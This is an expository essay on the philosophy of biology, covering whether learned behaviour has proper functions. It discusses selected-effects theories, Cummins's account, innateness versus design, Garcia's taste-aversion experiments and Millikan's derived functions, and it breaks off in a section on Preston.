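# Designed to learn: whether learned behaviour counts as proper functioning

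## What functioning properly means, and why learning raises a question

In biology and the philosophy of biology, a thing's function is what it is for. Hearts are for pumping blood, and a heart that pumps blood is functioning properly. Many systems, especially animals, learn from experience and then behave in ways that none of their ancestors did. Philosophers disagree about whether such learned behaviour has a function and, if so, where that function comes from.

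An animal eats an unfamiliar food, falls ill some hours later and avoids that food from then on. Most people would say that the animal is doing what it is supposed to do when it avoids the food. But the leading theory of what "supposed to" means here ties functions to what ancestors did, and none of this animal's ancestors avoided that food. Perhaps none of them ever encountered it.

### What a thing is for

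A heart pumps blood, makes a thumping noise and takes up room in the chest. Only the pumping is its function, although the noise is just as regular and is useful to a doctor with a stethoscope. A theory of function has to explain what sets the pumping apart.

The selected-effects theory defines a trait's proper function by its history. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defends the view that this function is the effect for which natural selection selected the trait. ("Proper" here means "one's own", from the Latin *proprius*.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reproduces the full definition, which has two conditions. An item's function is to do what earlier items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors, meaning roughly their success in passing on genes, including the copies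 carried by relatives. That contribution must also have caused natural selection to favour the genotype (genetic make-up) that produces items of this type. For example, ancestral hearts both pumped and thumped, but only the pumping helped keep their owners alive and so spread the genes for building hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and thumping is a by-product.

Only part of a trait's history is relevant to its function. Natural selection once favoured the forelimbs of the penguin's ancestors because they made flight possible, yet nobody thinks a penguin's flippers are for flying. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed versions of the theory in which only recent selection determines a trait's function.

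A broader definition comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who coined the term "proper function". *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) treats natural selection as only one of the histories that can give a thing a function. Very roughly, an item has a function if it is a copy of earlier items that performed that function, and if it exists because they performed it. This covers words and customs as well as organs. Under a second clause of the definition, an item can derive its function from the device that produced it. Millikan claimed that the whole definition also covers learned behaviour, so she thought it settled the case of the food-avoiding animal. Much of the later dispute is about whether that claim is right.

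An old objection to theories of this type is that William Harvey announced the function of the heart in the seventeenth century, long before anyone had heard of natural selection, so "function" can hardly mean "effect favoured by natural selection". Millikan replied that she was not trying to report what people mean by the word. Her definition is theoretical, like the chemist's statement that water is H2O, which was true before there were chemists. Neander accepted the historical theory but rejected this defence, arguing that conceptual analysis (working out what a term means to those who use it) has a proper place in the philosophy of science. The difference matters for learning because the strong impression that the animal is doing what it should counts as evidence if the aim is to analyse a concept people already have. It counts for less on Millikan's approach, since a good theory may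 show that first impressions are wrong, as chemistry does with fool's gold.

### Failing and malfunctioning

An item can have a function and not perform it. Millikan gives the example of a desk lamp, which lights up when someone presses the switch, but not when it is unplugged or under water. Nothing need be wrong with an unplugged lamp, whereas a lamp with a broken wire inside would stay dark in any socket. Only the broken lamp malfunctions, in the sense that the fault lies in the lamp itself. Similarly, healthy lungs fail to supply oxygen under water because there is no air to breathe, while badly scarred lungs may fail even in the best air.

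To draw this line, we need to know which surroundings are suitable, and Millikan showed that the obvious answers fail. Defining them as the conditions under which the item operates properly is circular, because "properly" is the word we are trying to explain. Average conditions don't work either. The average over the universe is nearly empty space at close to absolute zero. If we average only over the places where mice are, the right conditions for one mouse, Amos, would change if someone moved all the other mice into outer space. The suitable conditions also can't be those in which Amos would do best, because he would do best in a world without cats.

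History also determines the suitable conditions, which are those in which Amos's ancestors were living when their dispositions actually helped them survive. Millikan calls these Normal conditions, with a capital N to distinguish the term from the everyday word, because Normal conditions need not be common. For example, a mating display may fail most of the time, but its function is still to attract a mate. Its Normal conditions are those of the past occasions on which displays succeeded and so helped to explain why displays exist now.

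Functions are normative in the sense that they set a standard by which something can fail or be defective, but that standard is descriptive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who build theories of the mind on functions hold that no claim about what anyone ought to do follows from a function without further premises. For example, a tapeworm's hooks have the function of gripping the gut wall, but nobody is obliged to help them do it. Proper functioning also does not have to benefit the individual. In certain species of salmon, the working of the sex organs kills the fish. Whether an animal functions properly when it acts on what it has learned is therefore a separate question from whether the behaviour is good, or even good for the animal.

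### An account without history

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) defines a part's function by what it contributes now to something a larger system can do, not by the part's past. We explain a capacity of the system, such as the circulatory system's capacity to carry food, oxygen and wastes around the body, by breaking it down into simpler capacities of the parts. A part's function is whichever of its capacities the explanation relies on. The model is an assembly line, where a worker's function is the task that helps explain how the line makes its product, whatever else the worker can do. The heart functions as a pump because the standard account of circulation relies on its pumping.

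Learned behaviour poses no difficulty for Cummins's account. An animal's avoidance of a bad food helps explain how the animal stays healthy, and it has that role from the first day the animal avoids the food, regardless of what its ancestors did. If we needed only his notion of function, learning would raise few questions.

Cummins's account has trouble explaining malfunction. He wrote that if the function of something in a system is to pump, "then it must be capable of pumping". A heart too diseased to pump would then not have pumping as its function, so we could not say, as we want to, that it is failing at that function. Millikan pressed this point and added that, given an analysis of the water cycle, clouds arguably have the function of making rain on Cummins's account, although clouds are not for anything. She still thought the account explains what it is for a thing to *function as*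 a pump, which is different from having pumping as its purpose.

Some defenders of accounts like Cummins's reply that biology doesn't need a notion of malfunction. Others define malfunction statistically, so that an organ malfunctions if it does not do what organs of its kind typically do. The mating display already counts against the statistical definition, since a display that fails may be typical. Learned behaviour raises a further problem. If only one animal has learned a certain trick, a botched performance can be compared only with that animal's own earlier performances.

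Cummins also denied that selection explains why an organism has the parts it has. He argued that an organism has a part because its inherited genetic plan specifies it, whatever the part does for that organism. Selection can remove bad plans from a population, but it cannot alter a plan. For example, freshwater protozoa (single-celled organisms) pump out excess water with a small sac called the contractile vacuole. Some marine protozoa have no excess water to pump out but still have the sac, almost certainly because their genetic plan specifies it too. The objection is weaker against Neander's wording than it looks, because her definition requires only that selection favoured a genotype, and Cummins granted that selection can explain why a *sort* of organism exists. The objection also depends on the genetic plan being unaffected by what the part does for the organism, whereas in learning,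 the effects of an animal's past behaviour can change how that same animal behaves later.

### Ways of learning

A learning mechanism is the part of a system that changes its later behaviour or internal states in response to experience. These changes happen in several ways, and the differences affect what might give a learned behaviour or state a function.

In classical conditioning, an animal comes to respond to one event because another event has regularly followed it. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal that had preceded their food. An aversion to a food that made the animal ill is usually classed as classical conditioning too, since sickness follows the taste and the taste alone later repels the animal. Early behaviourists hoped to explain much more behaviour this way. Cummins relates that John Watson tried to explain how a rat runs a maze as a chain of conditioned responses, each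 triggered by the previous response or by something the rat met as a result, but the analysis "proved to be of limited value".

In operant conditioning, the consequences of a behaviour change how often the learner repeats it. A rat presses a lever more often if pressing it brings food, and less often if it brings a shock. This is a form of trial and error, in which the learner varies its attempts and keeps what succeeds. The attempts can be movements or, in humans, ideas tried out in the head.

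Individuals also learn from one another. In imitation, the learner copies what it sees another do and need not have experienced the consequences first. Testimony is learning from what others say. A child who hears that a certain berry is poisonous may avoid it for life without ever tasting it, so nothing in the child's own history has rewarded the avoidance.

### States that can be wrong

Learning changes an animal's internal states as well as its behaviour. It is natural to say that our animal now takes the food to be harmful. If so, some state of its brain has content, meaning that it represents the food as being a certain way and is correct only if the food is that way. The state misrepresents the food if, for instance, an infection caused the illness and the food was harmless.

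It is hard to explain how a physical state could have content, and the possibility of error makes it harder. Smoke means fire, and the rings in a tree stump mean years of growth. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and it cannot be false. If there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. But a thought can be about a fire that does not exist.

The simplest proposal is that a mental state means dog because dogs cause it. Now suppose that a man sees a fox at dusk and the fox causes the same state. We want to say that he has mistaken a fox for a dog. But if the state means whatever causes it, its content is "dog or fox", and he has made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to anything else that causes the state, so the state can never be wrong. Jerry Fodor, who made this difficulty famous, called it the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the content.

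The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains why it is not enough to count only the causes that operate in good conditions, such as daylight, a short distance and a clear view. Even in perfect light, the dog produces the state by way of an image on the retina. The image is also a cause, so the restriction does not explain why the state means the dog and not the image. Even if the state does mean dog in daylight, we still need to explain why it goes on meaning dog at dusk, when other things set it off.

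Functions seem to explain how a mental state can be in error, because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. If the state's function is to respond to dogs and a fox triggers it, the state has failed to perform its function, and that failure is the error. Theories that explain content in terms of functions are called teleosemantic, and they share any limits of the theory of functions. Natural selection may well have given our senses states for responding to edges and movement, but it has hardly had time to give anyone a state for responding to trams.

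### The puzzle

On the selected-effects theory as Neander stated it, an item has a function only if earlier items of its type had some effect, and natural selection favoured the genes behind them because of that effect. But a newly learned behaviour has no earlier items of its type in the animal's ancestry. So either it has no function, or its function comes from something other than the natural selection of behaviour of that type.

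Describing the behaviour more broadly may be the beginning of an answer. The animal's ancestors also avoided foods that had made them ill, so under that description the behaviour is not new. But the description fits every aversion such an animal acquires, whereas the question is about the function of avoiding this particular food. A full answer needs an account of how a general function yields a particular one.

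It is hard to accept that learned behaviour has no function. A guide dog that walked its owner into traffic would not be failing at anything its training gave it to do, and if teleosemantics is true, most human concepts would lose their content along with their functions. Those who look for another source of function have mainly considered two. The behaviour might derive its function from the mechanism that produced it, as Millikan's second clause allows, or learning might itself be a kind of selection that confers functions directly. Either source would have to distinguish the behaviour's function from its by-products and allow for failure, as natural selection does for the heart.

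## Design and innateness are different things

A trait is designed, in the sense that matters here, only if traits of its kind exist because natural selection favoured them for something they do. Whether a trait is innate depends instead on how the individual came to have it. Roughly speaking, an innate trait is one the individual has without having learned it. A trait can therefore be designed or innate without being both, so the fact that an animal learned a behaviour doesn't show that the behaviour falls outside the animal's design or has no function to perform or fail at.

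| | Innate | Not innate |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | the heart | a songbird's local song |
| Not designed | a hereditary disease | a scar |

### The four cases

The heart is a good example of an innate trait because no embryo learns to have one, and because hearts turn out much the same across the ordinary range of pregnancies. Even this could be doubted, since an embryo needs oxygen, food and a suitable womb to build a heart. But Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, point out that no trait is the work of genes alone, because genes do nothing by themselves. If needing an environment stopped a trait from being innate, no trait would be innate.

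In many songbird species, a young male learns his song from the adults he hears, and neighbouring populations may sing noticeably different versions. One might object that natural selection designed the ability to learn a song, and not the song. If the local version is only a few decades old, no distant ancestor sang it, and philosophers dispute whether that particular tune has a function. But the bird's ancestors did sing whatever the males around them sang, and selection could favour them for doing so.

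Mameli and Bateson describe a clearer case, the osprey, a bird of prey that snatches live fish from the water with its talons. Young ospreys learn this skill through long practice. Suppose that ancestral ospreys did not fish at all until a mutation led some of them to learn how, and that these birds raised more young. Fishing would then have spread by natural selection because of the food it brought in, even though every osprey that fished had to learn how. This history is hypothetical, but a possible case is enough to refute the claim that learned behaviour *cannot* be designed.

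Phenylketonuria is a hereditary disease in which the body cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins. The substance builds up and damages the brain. A child who eats a special diet from birth escapes most of the damage, but the disease is innate, because the child still has the metabolic fault and did not learn it or get it from the diet. Natural selection sometimes favours a gene that causes disease. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria better, while people with two copies have a serious form of anaemia. Selection favoured the gene because of the resistance, and the anaemia is a by-product, like the heart's thumping.

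Only some features of a scar are designed. Wound healing is surely designed, and the new tissue serves its purpose by closing the wound and keeping out infection. The pale mark that remains for decades does not serve that purpose. The shortened limbs of children whose mothers took the drug thalidomide during pregnancy are a clearer example of a trait that isn't designed. Without the drug, these children would have had ordinary limbs, and no process evolved to produce short ones.

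### What "innate" might mean

So far "innate" has had only a rough definition, and a better one might remove the difference between innateness and design. Mameli and Bateson compared 26 candidate definitions, asking whether each would be useful to scientists and fit people's ordinary judgements about examples. They found none entirely satisfactory. Four of the ideas they examined are especially influential.

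The simplest definition of an innate trait is one that is not learned. The osprey's fishing is designed and learned, while phenylketonuria is unlearned and not designed, so neither design nor innateness implies the other. One problem with this definition is that a scar is also unlearned, but nobody calls it innate. Another is that theorists disagree about what learning is. Some take it to be the testing of hypotheses, while others count any change that sensory input makes in a network of nerve cells. A brain structure that develops in response to visual input could be learned in the broad sense even if the animal never tested a hypothesis.

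The philosopher André Ariew proposed that a trait is innate if it is *canalised*, meaning that its development is insensitive to variation in the environment. Many designed traits are sensitive to the environment. In some turtle species, eggs develop into females above about 30 °C and into males at lower temperatures. A bee larva becomes a queen or a worker depending on the amount and quality of its food. In both cases selection favoured a mechanism that responds to the surroundings, so the sensitivity is part of the design. Huntington's disease, on the other hand, has no function, but it develops in nearly everyone who inherits the full mutation and lives long enough, wherever they live and whatever they eat.

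Mameli and Bateson object that the development of every trait is insensitive to something. Human limbs develop normally however much television a pregnant woman watches, but not if she takes thalidomide. They consider a stricter version, on which a trait is canalised only if some mechanism evolved to ensure that it develops despite certain disturbances. This version makes innate traits designed, or very nearly so, but only because its definition requires a history of selection. It also implies, awkwardly, that hereditary diseases are not innate, since no mechanism evolved to protect their development. It does not make all designed traits innate, because selection can favour development that varies with circumstances.

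A trait can be typical of a species without being innate or designed, although another proposal equates the innate with the typical, as people often do when they talk about universal human nature. In many bird species, all normal members learn the same song from one another. All human hearts thump, but thumping is not their function. Selection designed queen bees just as it designed workers, even though queens are rare.

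Richard Samuels's definition applies only to the mind. A cognitive trait is innate if it is *psychologically primitive*, meaning that psychology could not explain, even in principle, how the individual acquired it, and if it results from normal development. The second condition excludes, for example, personality changes that follow a brain injury. A newly hatched chick's habit of following its mother is designed but not primitive, since the chick must first learn which bird she is. The blind spot in each human eye is primitive, because the anatomy of the retina, not psychology, explains why we see nothing at that point, but it is not designed, because it has no use. Samuels admits that he still needs an account of normal development. Even if "normal" turned out to mean "as natural selection designed it", the blind spot would still meet the condition, as a by-product of a normally developed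 eye.

Innateness also differs from heritability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* stresses. Heritability measures how much of the variation in a population comes from genetic differences. If everyone in a population has two legs except those who have lost one in an accident, the heritability of having two legs is zero, even though legs are as good an example of a designed and innate trait as hearts are.

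Mameli and Bateson also considered defining innate traits as those that selection favoured by acting on genetic differences. This definition misclassifies examples we have already met, because it counts the osprey's learned fishing as innate and phenylketonuria as not innate.

Mameli and Bateson were left with eight definitions, each describing a property that biologists can study. They judged that the osprey's fishing clearly has four of these properties and clearly lacks two, while phenylketonuria clearly has three and clearly lacks four. A few examples cannot settle whether the properties usually occur together, and Mameli and Bateson leave that open. If the properties do cluster, "innate" could be a useful name for the cluster. Until someone shows that they do, Mameli and Bateson advise scientists to name the particular property they mean.

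This advice matters most for evolutionary psychology. Evolutionary psychologists often work out which mental abilities would have helped our ancestors in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago, and conclude that those abilities now develop in all normal people. This inference from design to innateness needs separate evidence that the abilities still develop in the same way in surroundings as different as a modern city. *The conceptual critique of innateness* (2018) considers another argument for dropping the word "innate", that calling a trait innate discourages research into how it develops. But Dhein defends the contrast between instinct and learning against this kind of criticism.

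### What people mean by the word

Griffiths, Machery and Linquist (2008), in *The Vernacular Concept of Innateness*, investigated how people with no training in biology use the word "innate". They suspected that such people think animals have an inner nature, and look for three signs that a trait belongs to it: the trait is fixed, meaning it develops the same way whatever the surroundings; it is typical of the species; and it has a purpose.

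The participants read realistic descriptions of birdsong. In one description, for example, a male's song does not depend on the songs he heard when young, different males of the species sing different songs, and singing attracts mates. Other descriptions changed one or more of these three facts, which gives eight possible combinations. The participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the song was innate.

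According to Griffiths and colleagues, the results explain both why philosophers' definitions of innateness are attractive and why they all meet convincing counterexamples. On their account, each definition captures one of the features people use to judge whether a trait is innate, so it seems right until we meet a trait that has that feature but lacks the others. If purpose is one of those features, hearing that a song attracts mates would make people more likely to call it innate, even when the bird has learned it. It is less clear how much purpose matters, since fixity and typicality stood out in later work with Australian students. The studies are evidence about how people use the word "innate", and even if people do tend to infer innateness from purpose, that would not make the inference a good one.

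### Lorenz and Lehrman

Some scientists have deliberately connected design with innateness. In the 1930s Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of the biological study of behaviour, held that every basic unit of behaviour is either instinctive, because genes determine it, or acquired through experience. Mameli and Bateson report that he thought only evolution could explain instinctive behaviour and only the individual's development could explain acquired behaviour. If so, nothing learned could be an evolutionary adaptation, and the osprey's fishing would be impossible to classify.

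The psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this view in 1953. He argued that every trait results from development, whatever its evolutionary origin, and that experience often contributes in ways that are not obvious. He later added that "nature selects for outcomes". If catching fish keeps ospreys alive, selection can favour catching fish whether or not the birds have to learn it. Niko Tinbergen, who had extended Lorenz's research programme, conceded that the distinction between innate and non-innate was a poor tool for studying behaviour.

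In a 1965 book, Lorenz too conceded that all traits need an environment and have a developmental explanation. But he thought biologists should ask where the *fit* between behaviour and the world comes from. For example, male sticklebacks attack objects that are red underneath, and rival males have red bellies. Lorenz claimed that males do this even if they have never met another male. He concluded that they cannot have learned what a rival looks like, so the match must come from natural selection. Mameli and Bateson note that nobody has replicated the famous stickleback experiment he relied on. Lorenz recognised only two sources of fit, natural selection and adjustment during the individual's life, which included learning.

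Lehrman replied in 1970 that experience cannot be neatly sorted into the kind that gives an animal information and the kind that merely allows it to develop. For example, mallard ducklings are better at recognising the adult call of their species if they heard their own calls while still in the egg, even though these differ from the adult call in many ways. Hearing their own calls does not teach ducklings what adults sound like, but it does more than keep them alive, so it does not fit neatly into either kind.

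Lorenz made another argument in this period that does not depend on sorting experience in this way. He pointed out that learning usually improves an animal's behaviour, and that this needs explaining. Experience alone does not make an animal repeat what brings food and stop doing what brings pain. An animal that came to repeat whatever injured it would also be learning. Lorenz's explanation was that evolution had built in what counts as success, because animals that found food rewarding and injury punishing left more descendants. This makes it hard to regard learning as an alternative to evolutionary design, since learning relies on standards that evolution supplied. However, it does not show that each thing an animal learns has its own function.

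### Rats and bright, noisy water

Besides building in standards of success, evolution can influence which events an animal connects, as experiments on rats showed. In the 1950s the psychologist John Garcia was studying the effects of low doses of radiation when he noticed that irradiated rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where the water came in plastic bottles, but not in their home cages, where the bottles were glass. He suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste. When he and his colleagues flavoured the water in the chamber with saccharin, the rats drank far less of it.

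Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, then tested whether the type of cue matters. Rats drank saccharin-flavoured water, and each lick set off a light and a noise. The experimenters made some rats ill with lithium chloride or radiation, and gave others an electric shock to the feet. After several trials, they tested the rats with the taste and with the light and noise separately. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite.

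Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, explains that two simpler explanations don't predict this reversal, in which the two groups avoided different things. If tastes were just easier for rats to notice, both groups would have avoided the taste more. If illness were just a worse punishment than shock, the ill rats would have avoided both cues more. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper reporting the experiment, with some reviewers complaining of too many treatments and others of too few. His team repeated the experiment with food pellets and got the same pattern. Shock made rats avoid pellets by size, and illness made them avoid pellets by taste.

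The 1966 experiment had a serious weakness because it lacked control groups. Illness might make a rat wary of any unfamiliar taste for a while, and shock might make it wary of lights and noises, even if the rat had not connected the cue with the punishment. In 1981, Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects are real, but that neither was detectable six hours later. They then designed an experiment to rule them out. Each rat experienced one cue, either a light or the taste of saccharin, followed once by either illness or shock. The next day it received the other punishment without the cue, so that all these rats had been both ill and shocked. Miller and Domjan tested the rats four days later. Those that had met the light before the shock, or the taste before the illness, almost completely stopped drinking when the cue was present. Rats given the other two pairings showed no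 sign of learning.

So rats do connect illness with taste and shock with light. These experiments do not show why, but natural selection is a plausible explanation, because a wild rat's sickness is much more likely to come from something it ate than from something it saw or heard.

### The rat that ate soap

In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Millikan (1990) uses Garcia's findings to argue that an animal's own history can give it a new purpose. A rat that falls ill after a meal later avoids the taste of what it ate, but not food that looks the same, the place where it ate, or the kind of nesting material it gathered that day. Rats seem to have an inborn mechanism that makes them follow a specific rule: if illness follows eating a substance, do not eat anything with that taste again. Following this rule helped ancestral rats avoid poison, which is why rats have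 the mechanism now. Millikan concludes that following it is one of the rat's *biological purposes*, her term here for proper functions.

Suppose a rat eats soap and becomes ill. The general rule, together with the illness, implies a particular rule against eating what tastes like soap. From then on, the rat cannot obey the general rule unless it also obeys this one. According to Millikan, the rat therefore acquires the biological purpose of avoiding the taste of soap as soon as it falls ill, even if something else caused the illness. A rat that has never been ill after eating soap has no such purpose, and this rat may be the first ever to have it.

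A male hoverfly can follow its inborn rule for intercepting females without any lasting change in its body, whereas a rat's nervous system has to change through learning before the rat can follow its food rule. She argues that this difference in how the animals carry out their rules doesn't matter. Both have their rules because following them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.

The soap case requires a stronger claim than the osprey case. Ancestral ospreys caught fish, so selection could favour fishing directly, but it may never have been able to favour avoiding soap. Millikan therefore needs the further principle that a function to follow a general rule is also a function to do whatever the rule requires in the animal's present situation. This is the idea behind what she calls derived functions. Someone could reject that principle and still agree that some learned behaviour is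 designed.

The argument does not depend on rats having special equipment for learning about food, although Garcia's results suggest that they do. Millikan asks us to suppose instead that all animals learn everything by a single general process of operant conditioning. We would still have to explain how that process helped the animals' ancestors, including how it picked out reliable causes of reward and how rewards were connected with the animals' well-being. That explanation, applied to one animal in its own circumstances, would determine what its learned behaviour is for. Millikan therefore counts riding a bicycle among the biological purposes of a circus poodle that has learned to do it, because that is how this poodle gets its dinner. She accepts this even though most people would call cycling unnatural for a dog.

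## Functions that learned behaviour inherits from the learning mechanism

Millikan's soap example relies on the principle that a general function extends to whatever it requires in the animal's present situation. Her argument for this principle comes from her theory of derived functions, which she first published in a 1984 book. She explained the theory again in *Biofunctions* (2002), where she complained that almost everyone who wrote about her work had overlooked or misunderstood it.

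### The same job in new circumstances

An adding machine may display 237 on one occasion and 257,000 on another, but both times it gives the sum of the numbers entered. Millikan thinks we should describe biological functions in this way too, as generally as a single explanation of how the item works allows.

Millikan borrows an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Fruit flies exposed to extreme heat over many generations evolve thicker skins, which would also protect them from cold. Sober and Millikan say the function of the thick skin is insulation, not just protection from heat, because the skin slows the flow of heat in the same way in hot and cold conditions. Similarly, the balance organs of the inner ear still perform their function when an astronaut walks on the Moon, although our ancestors never lived in such weak gravity.

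Under this principle, if a rat's learning mechanism connects soap with sickness by the same process that connected older poisons with sickness in its ancestors, a description of the mechanism's function that mentioned only those poisons would be too narrow. But the principle does not make every function general. Millikan notes that an adding machine that looked up each answer in a stored table would have no general way of adding. Similarly, a rat with a separate inborn aversion to each of six poisons would have six narrow functions, none concerning soap.

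### The chameleon and the bee

Millikan's standard example is the mechanism that rearranges the pigment in a chameleon's skin. On the usual story, its function is to make the skin match whatever the chameleon is sitting on, so that predators do not see it. *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff's recent defence of Millikan, treats this story as an assumption, since chameleons may also change colour to signal to one another. If the story is right, the mechanism has a relational function, which is a function to produce something that stands in a given relation to something else. The mechanism produces the match without producing the background, just as a carver produces a wooden spoon without producing the wood.

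On a brown branch, the mechanism can do this job only by turning the skin brown. This is then its *adapted function*, which it has because of its relational function and its present surroundings. It loses that function when the chameleon climbs onto a green leaf. "Adapted" here means adjusted to the circumstances and has nothing to do with evolutionary adaptation. Brown itself is not useful, because a green skin on a green leaf hides the animal just as well.

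Once the skin has turned brown, the colour too has the function of hiding the chameleon, because the mechanism produces it to do this. Millikan calls this a derived function. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in their *Introduction* to a book of essays on Millikan, stress that a skin pattern can have a derived function even if no chameleon has ever displayed that exact pattern.

A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other workers fly in the direction indicated by the angle of her movements. The mechanism that produces the dance has several functions, each performed by way of the one before: to produce a dance that corresponds to the location of the nectar, to get other bees to fly there, and to bring in nectar. If the nectar lies to the southeast, the mechanism has the adapted functions of producing a southeast dance and sending workers southeast. The dance itself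 then has the derived functions of sending workers southeast and bringing in nectar. A derived function need not be new, since every successful dance brings in nectar.

When a bee's dance sends workers southeast, perhaps no bee in its lineage has ever danced for exactly that direction before. Millikan argues that the dance is new only under a narrow description. All the dances of one species have the same general function of making workers fly in a direction that bears a fixed relation to the form of the dance. Earlier dances did this, and natural selection favoured the mechanisms behind them partly for that reason. A dance of this particular form performs the general function by sending workers southeast.

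### What it takes to have a derived function

Roloff states the conditions for a derived function exactly. Suppose that a mechanism produces an item. The item has an effect, F2, as a derived function if and only if:

1. the mechanism has both F1 and F2 as proper functions;
2. the mechanism performs F2 by first performing F1;
3. the mechanism produced the item in a way that approximates, to some undefined degree, the Normal way in which such mechanisms perform F1.

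In the cases that matter here, F1 is producing the item. For the bee, F1 is producing a dance that corresponds to the nectar's location, and F2 might be sending workers there. The first condition ensures that an item can inherit a function only from a mechanism that already has one.

Because F2 must come about by way of F1, an item does not inherit all of its producer's functions. Some functions of a single thing are independent of each other, as when a duck's feathers keep it warm and also help it float. Others run in parallel, as when blood carries oxygen and hormones at once. If the chameleon's pigment mechanism also evolved to signal to rivals, and does this separately from hiding the animal, a colour it produces for camouflage does not acquire the function of signalling.

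The last condition is that the item came about in approximately the Normal way, which is the way that explains past successes in performing the function. In those successes, the chameleon's background guided the choice of colour and the nectar's location guided the dance. Roloff requires only an approximation because things that come out wrong can still have functions.

### A sea otter's diet

Sea otters learn from their mothers what to eat. Millikan supposes that this learning depends on one or more mechanisms whose relational function is to make a pup disposed to eat whatever its mother eats. The table uses the example of a pup whose mother eats sea urchins.

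| Stage | What the learning mechanism is for | What it is for, given this pup's experience | What the learned habit is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | making the pup disposed to eat what its mother eats | making the pup disposed to eat sea urchins | (the habit is the product of this stage) |
| Eating | getting the pup to collect and eat that food | getting the pup to collect and eat sea urchins | getting the pup to collect and eat sea urchins |
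| Result | nourishing the pup | nourishing the pup | nourishing the pup |

Millikan's account ends with eating, and the last row of the table adds the obvious reason why such a mechanism would evolve. In the table, "habit" refers to the lasting state that learning leaves in the pup. Each act of collecting an urchin has the further function of nourishing the pup. A pup whose mother eats abalone, a kind of shellfish, acquires a habit with a different function by the same steps. So would a pup whose mother was the first otter to eat a certain food.

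The learning mechanism's general function and the mother's diet together determine that this pup's habit is for eating urchins. The broad description "eating what its mother eats" does not explain this by itself, because it does not specify her diet.

The account also separates functions from by-products and allows for failure. A feeding otter leaves broken shell on the seabed, but the learning mechanism did not evolve to produce litter, so littering is not a function of the habit. If someone moves the pup to a bay without urchins, its habit fails because the surroundings are unsuitable. If an injury disrupts the habit so that the pup ignores urchins in front of it, the fault lies in the habit itself.

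Millikan extends this reasoning to skills that look much less natural. A dog that brings its owner the newspaper for a reward uses its mouth for carrying, which is one of the mouth's functions. Carrying newspapers is only an adapted function of its mouth, given what the dog has experienced. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that the human brain could hardly have evolved for reading, writing and arithmetic. Millikan replied that people acquire these skills through general learning mechanisms, such as imitation and instruction, so the skills can have derived functions. On her view, reading needs no separate evolutionary history, because a new derived function is always part of an older relational function at work in new circumstances.

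### Concepts of new things

A common objection to teleosemantics is that it cannot explain thoughts about trams or microwave ovens, because no mechanism evolved to respond to them. Kingsbury argues in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* that the details of Millikan's theory answer this objection.

Roloff uses the concept of democracy as an example. Humans plausibly have mechanisms with the relational function of forming a concept of whatever they have just encountered, and the further function of collecting and storing information about it. When a girl first hears about democracy, her mechanism acquires the adapted function of forming a concept of democracy. That concept has the derived function of collecting and storing information about democracies. The mechanism is performing the same relational function it performed in her ancestors, even though none of them had a concept with this derived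 function.

These steps can repeat because, as Millikan points out, the product of one mechanism may itself have a relational function. A learned concept, for example, helps to form beliefs, which have derived functions of their own. A very general mechanism can therefore produce thoughts quite unlike any that its ancestors produced.

The democracy example depends on the girl having encountered a definite thing. But she heard a word, listened to a teacher and perhaps thought about one country's elections. The mechanism's function can make the new concept a concept of democracy only if something in that function picks out the political system from everything else present. Roloff explains how a concept could have a function concerning something new, but not which new thing the function concerns.

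The philosopher Justin Garson doubts that derived functions can explain thoughts about democracy. He thinks Millikan's explanation of the bee's dance relies on the dance having parts. A bee can send a new message by changing the angle or speed of her movements, much as we make a new sentence from old words. Changing these parts may indicate a new patch of flowers, but it will never produce a thought about communism.

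Roloff replies that Garson has mistaken a limit of bees for a limit of derived functions. The bee dance can vary only in matters such as direction and distance, and its subject is always nectar. The otter example supports this reply, because a pup does not build its diet out of the parts of a signal. Roloff also notes that Garson and his co-author David Papineau accept a very open-ended case themselves, since they grant that classical conditioning has the function of forming associations that represent whatever regularities an animal meets.

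So derived functions are not limited to recombination. It is less certain that humans form concepts by one general process. Roloff calls this plausible but does not set out to prove it. It matters, as Millikan's adding machine shows, because if we formed concepts of animals and of political systems by quite separate processes, the evolutionary history of the first process would not give functions to the products of the second.

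### Whether the account is ad hoc

Garson also finds derived functions inelegant, though he grants that they work. He objects that Millikan first limits direct functions, which items have through the selection of their own kind, to copies of earlier items, and then adds a second sort of function to cover some of the items she excluded. Garson prefers a basic theory that covers those items from the start, and his own theory allows some kinds of learning to create functions directly.

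Roloff answers that relational functions are already part of the basic theory. Natural selection favoured the chameleon's pigment mechanism because it matched the skin to the background. No single colour explains the mechanism's success, so we cannot describe its history without mentioning that relation. Saying that the mechanism has the adapted function of turning the skin brown means only that it has this relational function and that the chameleon is now sitting on something brown. Roloff adds that Garson's theory would need the same distinctions, since some of the functions that learning created directly would also be relational.

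This is a good defence of adapted functions, which belong to the mechanism throughout. Derived functions require a further step, because they belong to something the mechanism has made. Roloff regards this step as redescription too. On this view, the brown colour continues what the mechanism was doing, and its function is whatever the mechanism still has to achieve once the colour is there. But "the mechanism is for hiding the chameleon by turning it brown" and "the brown colour is for hiding the chameleon" have different subjects, and it is fair to ask why anyone who accepts the first must accept the second.

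### One notion of function or two

In 1998, the philosopher Beth Preston argued that the selection behind a derived function need not resemble the selection behind a direct one. For example, a particular shade of green on one chameleon need not have the long history of selection that hearts have.

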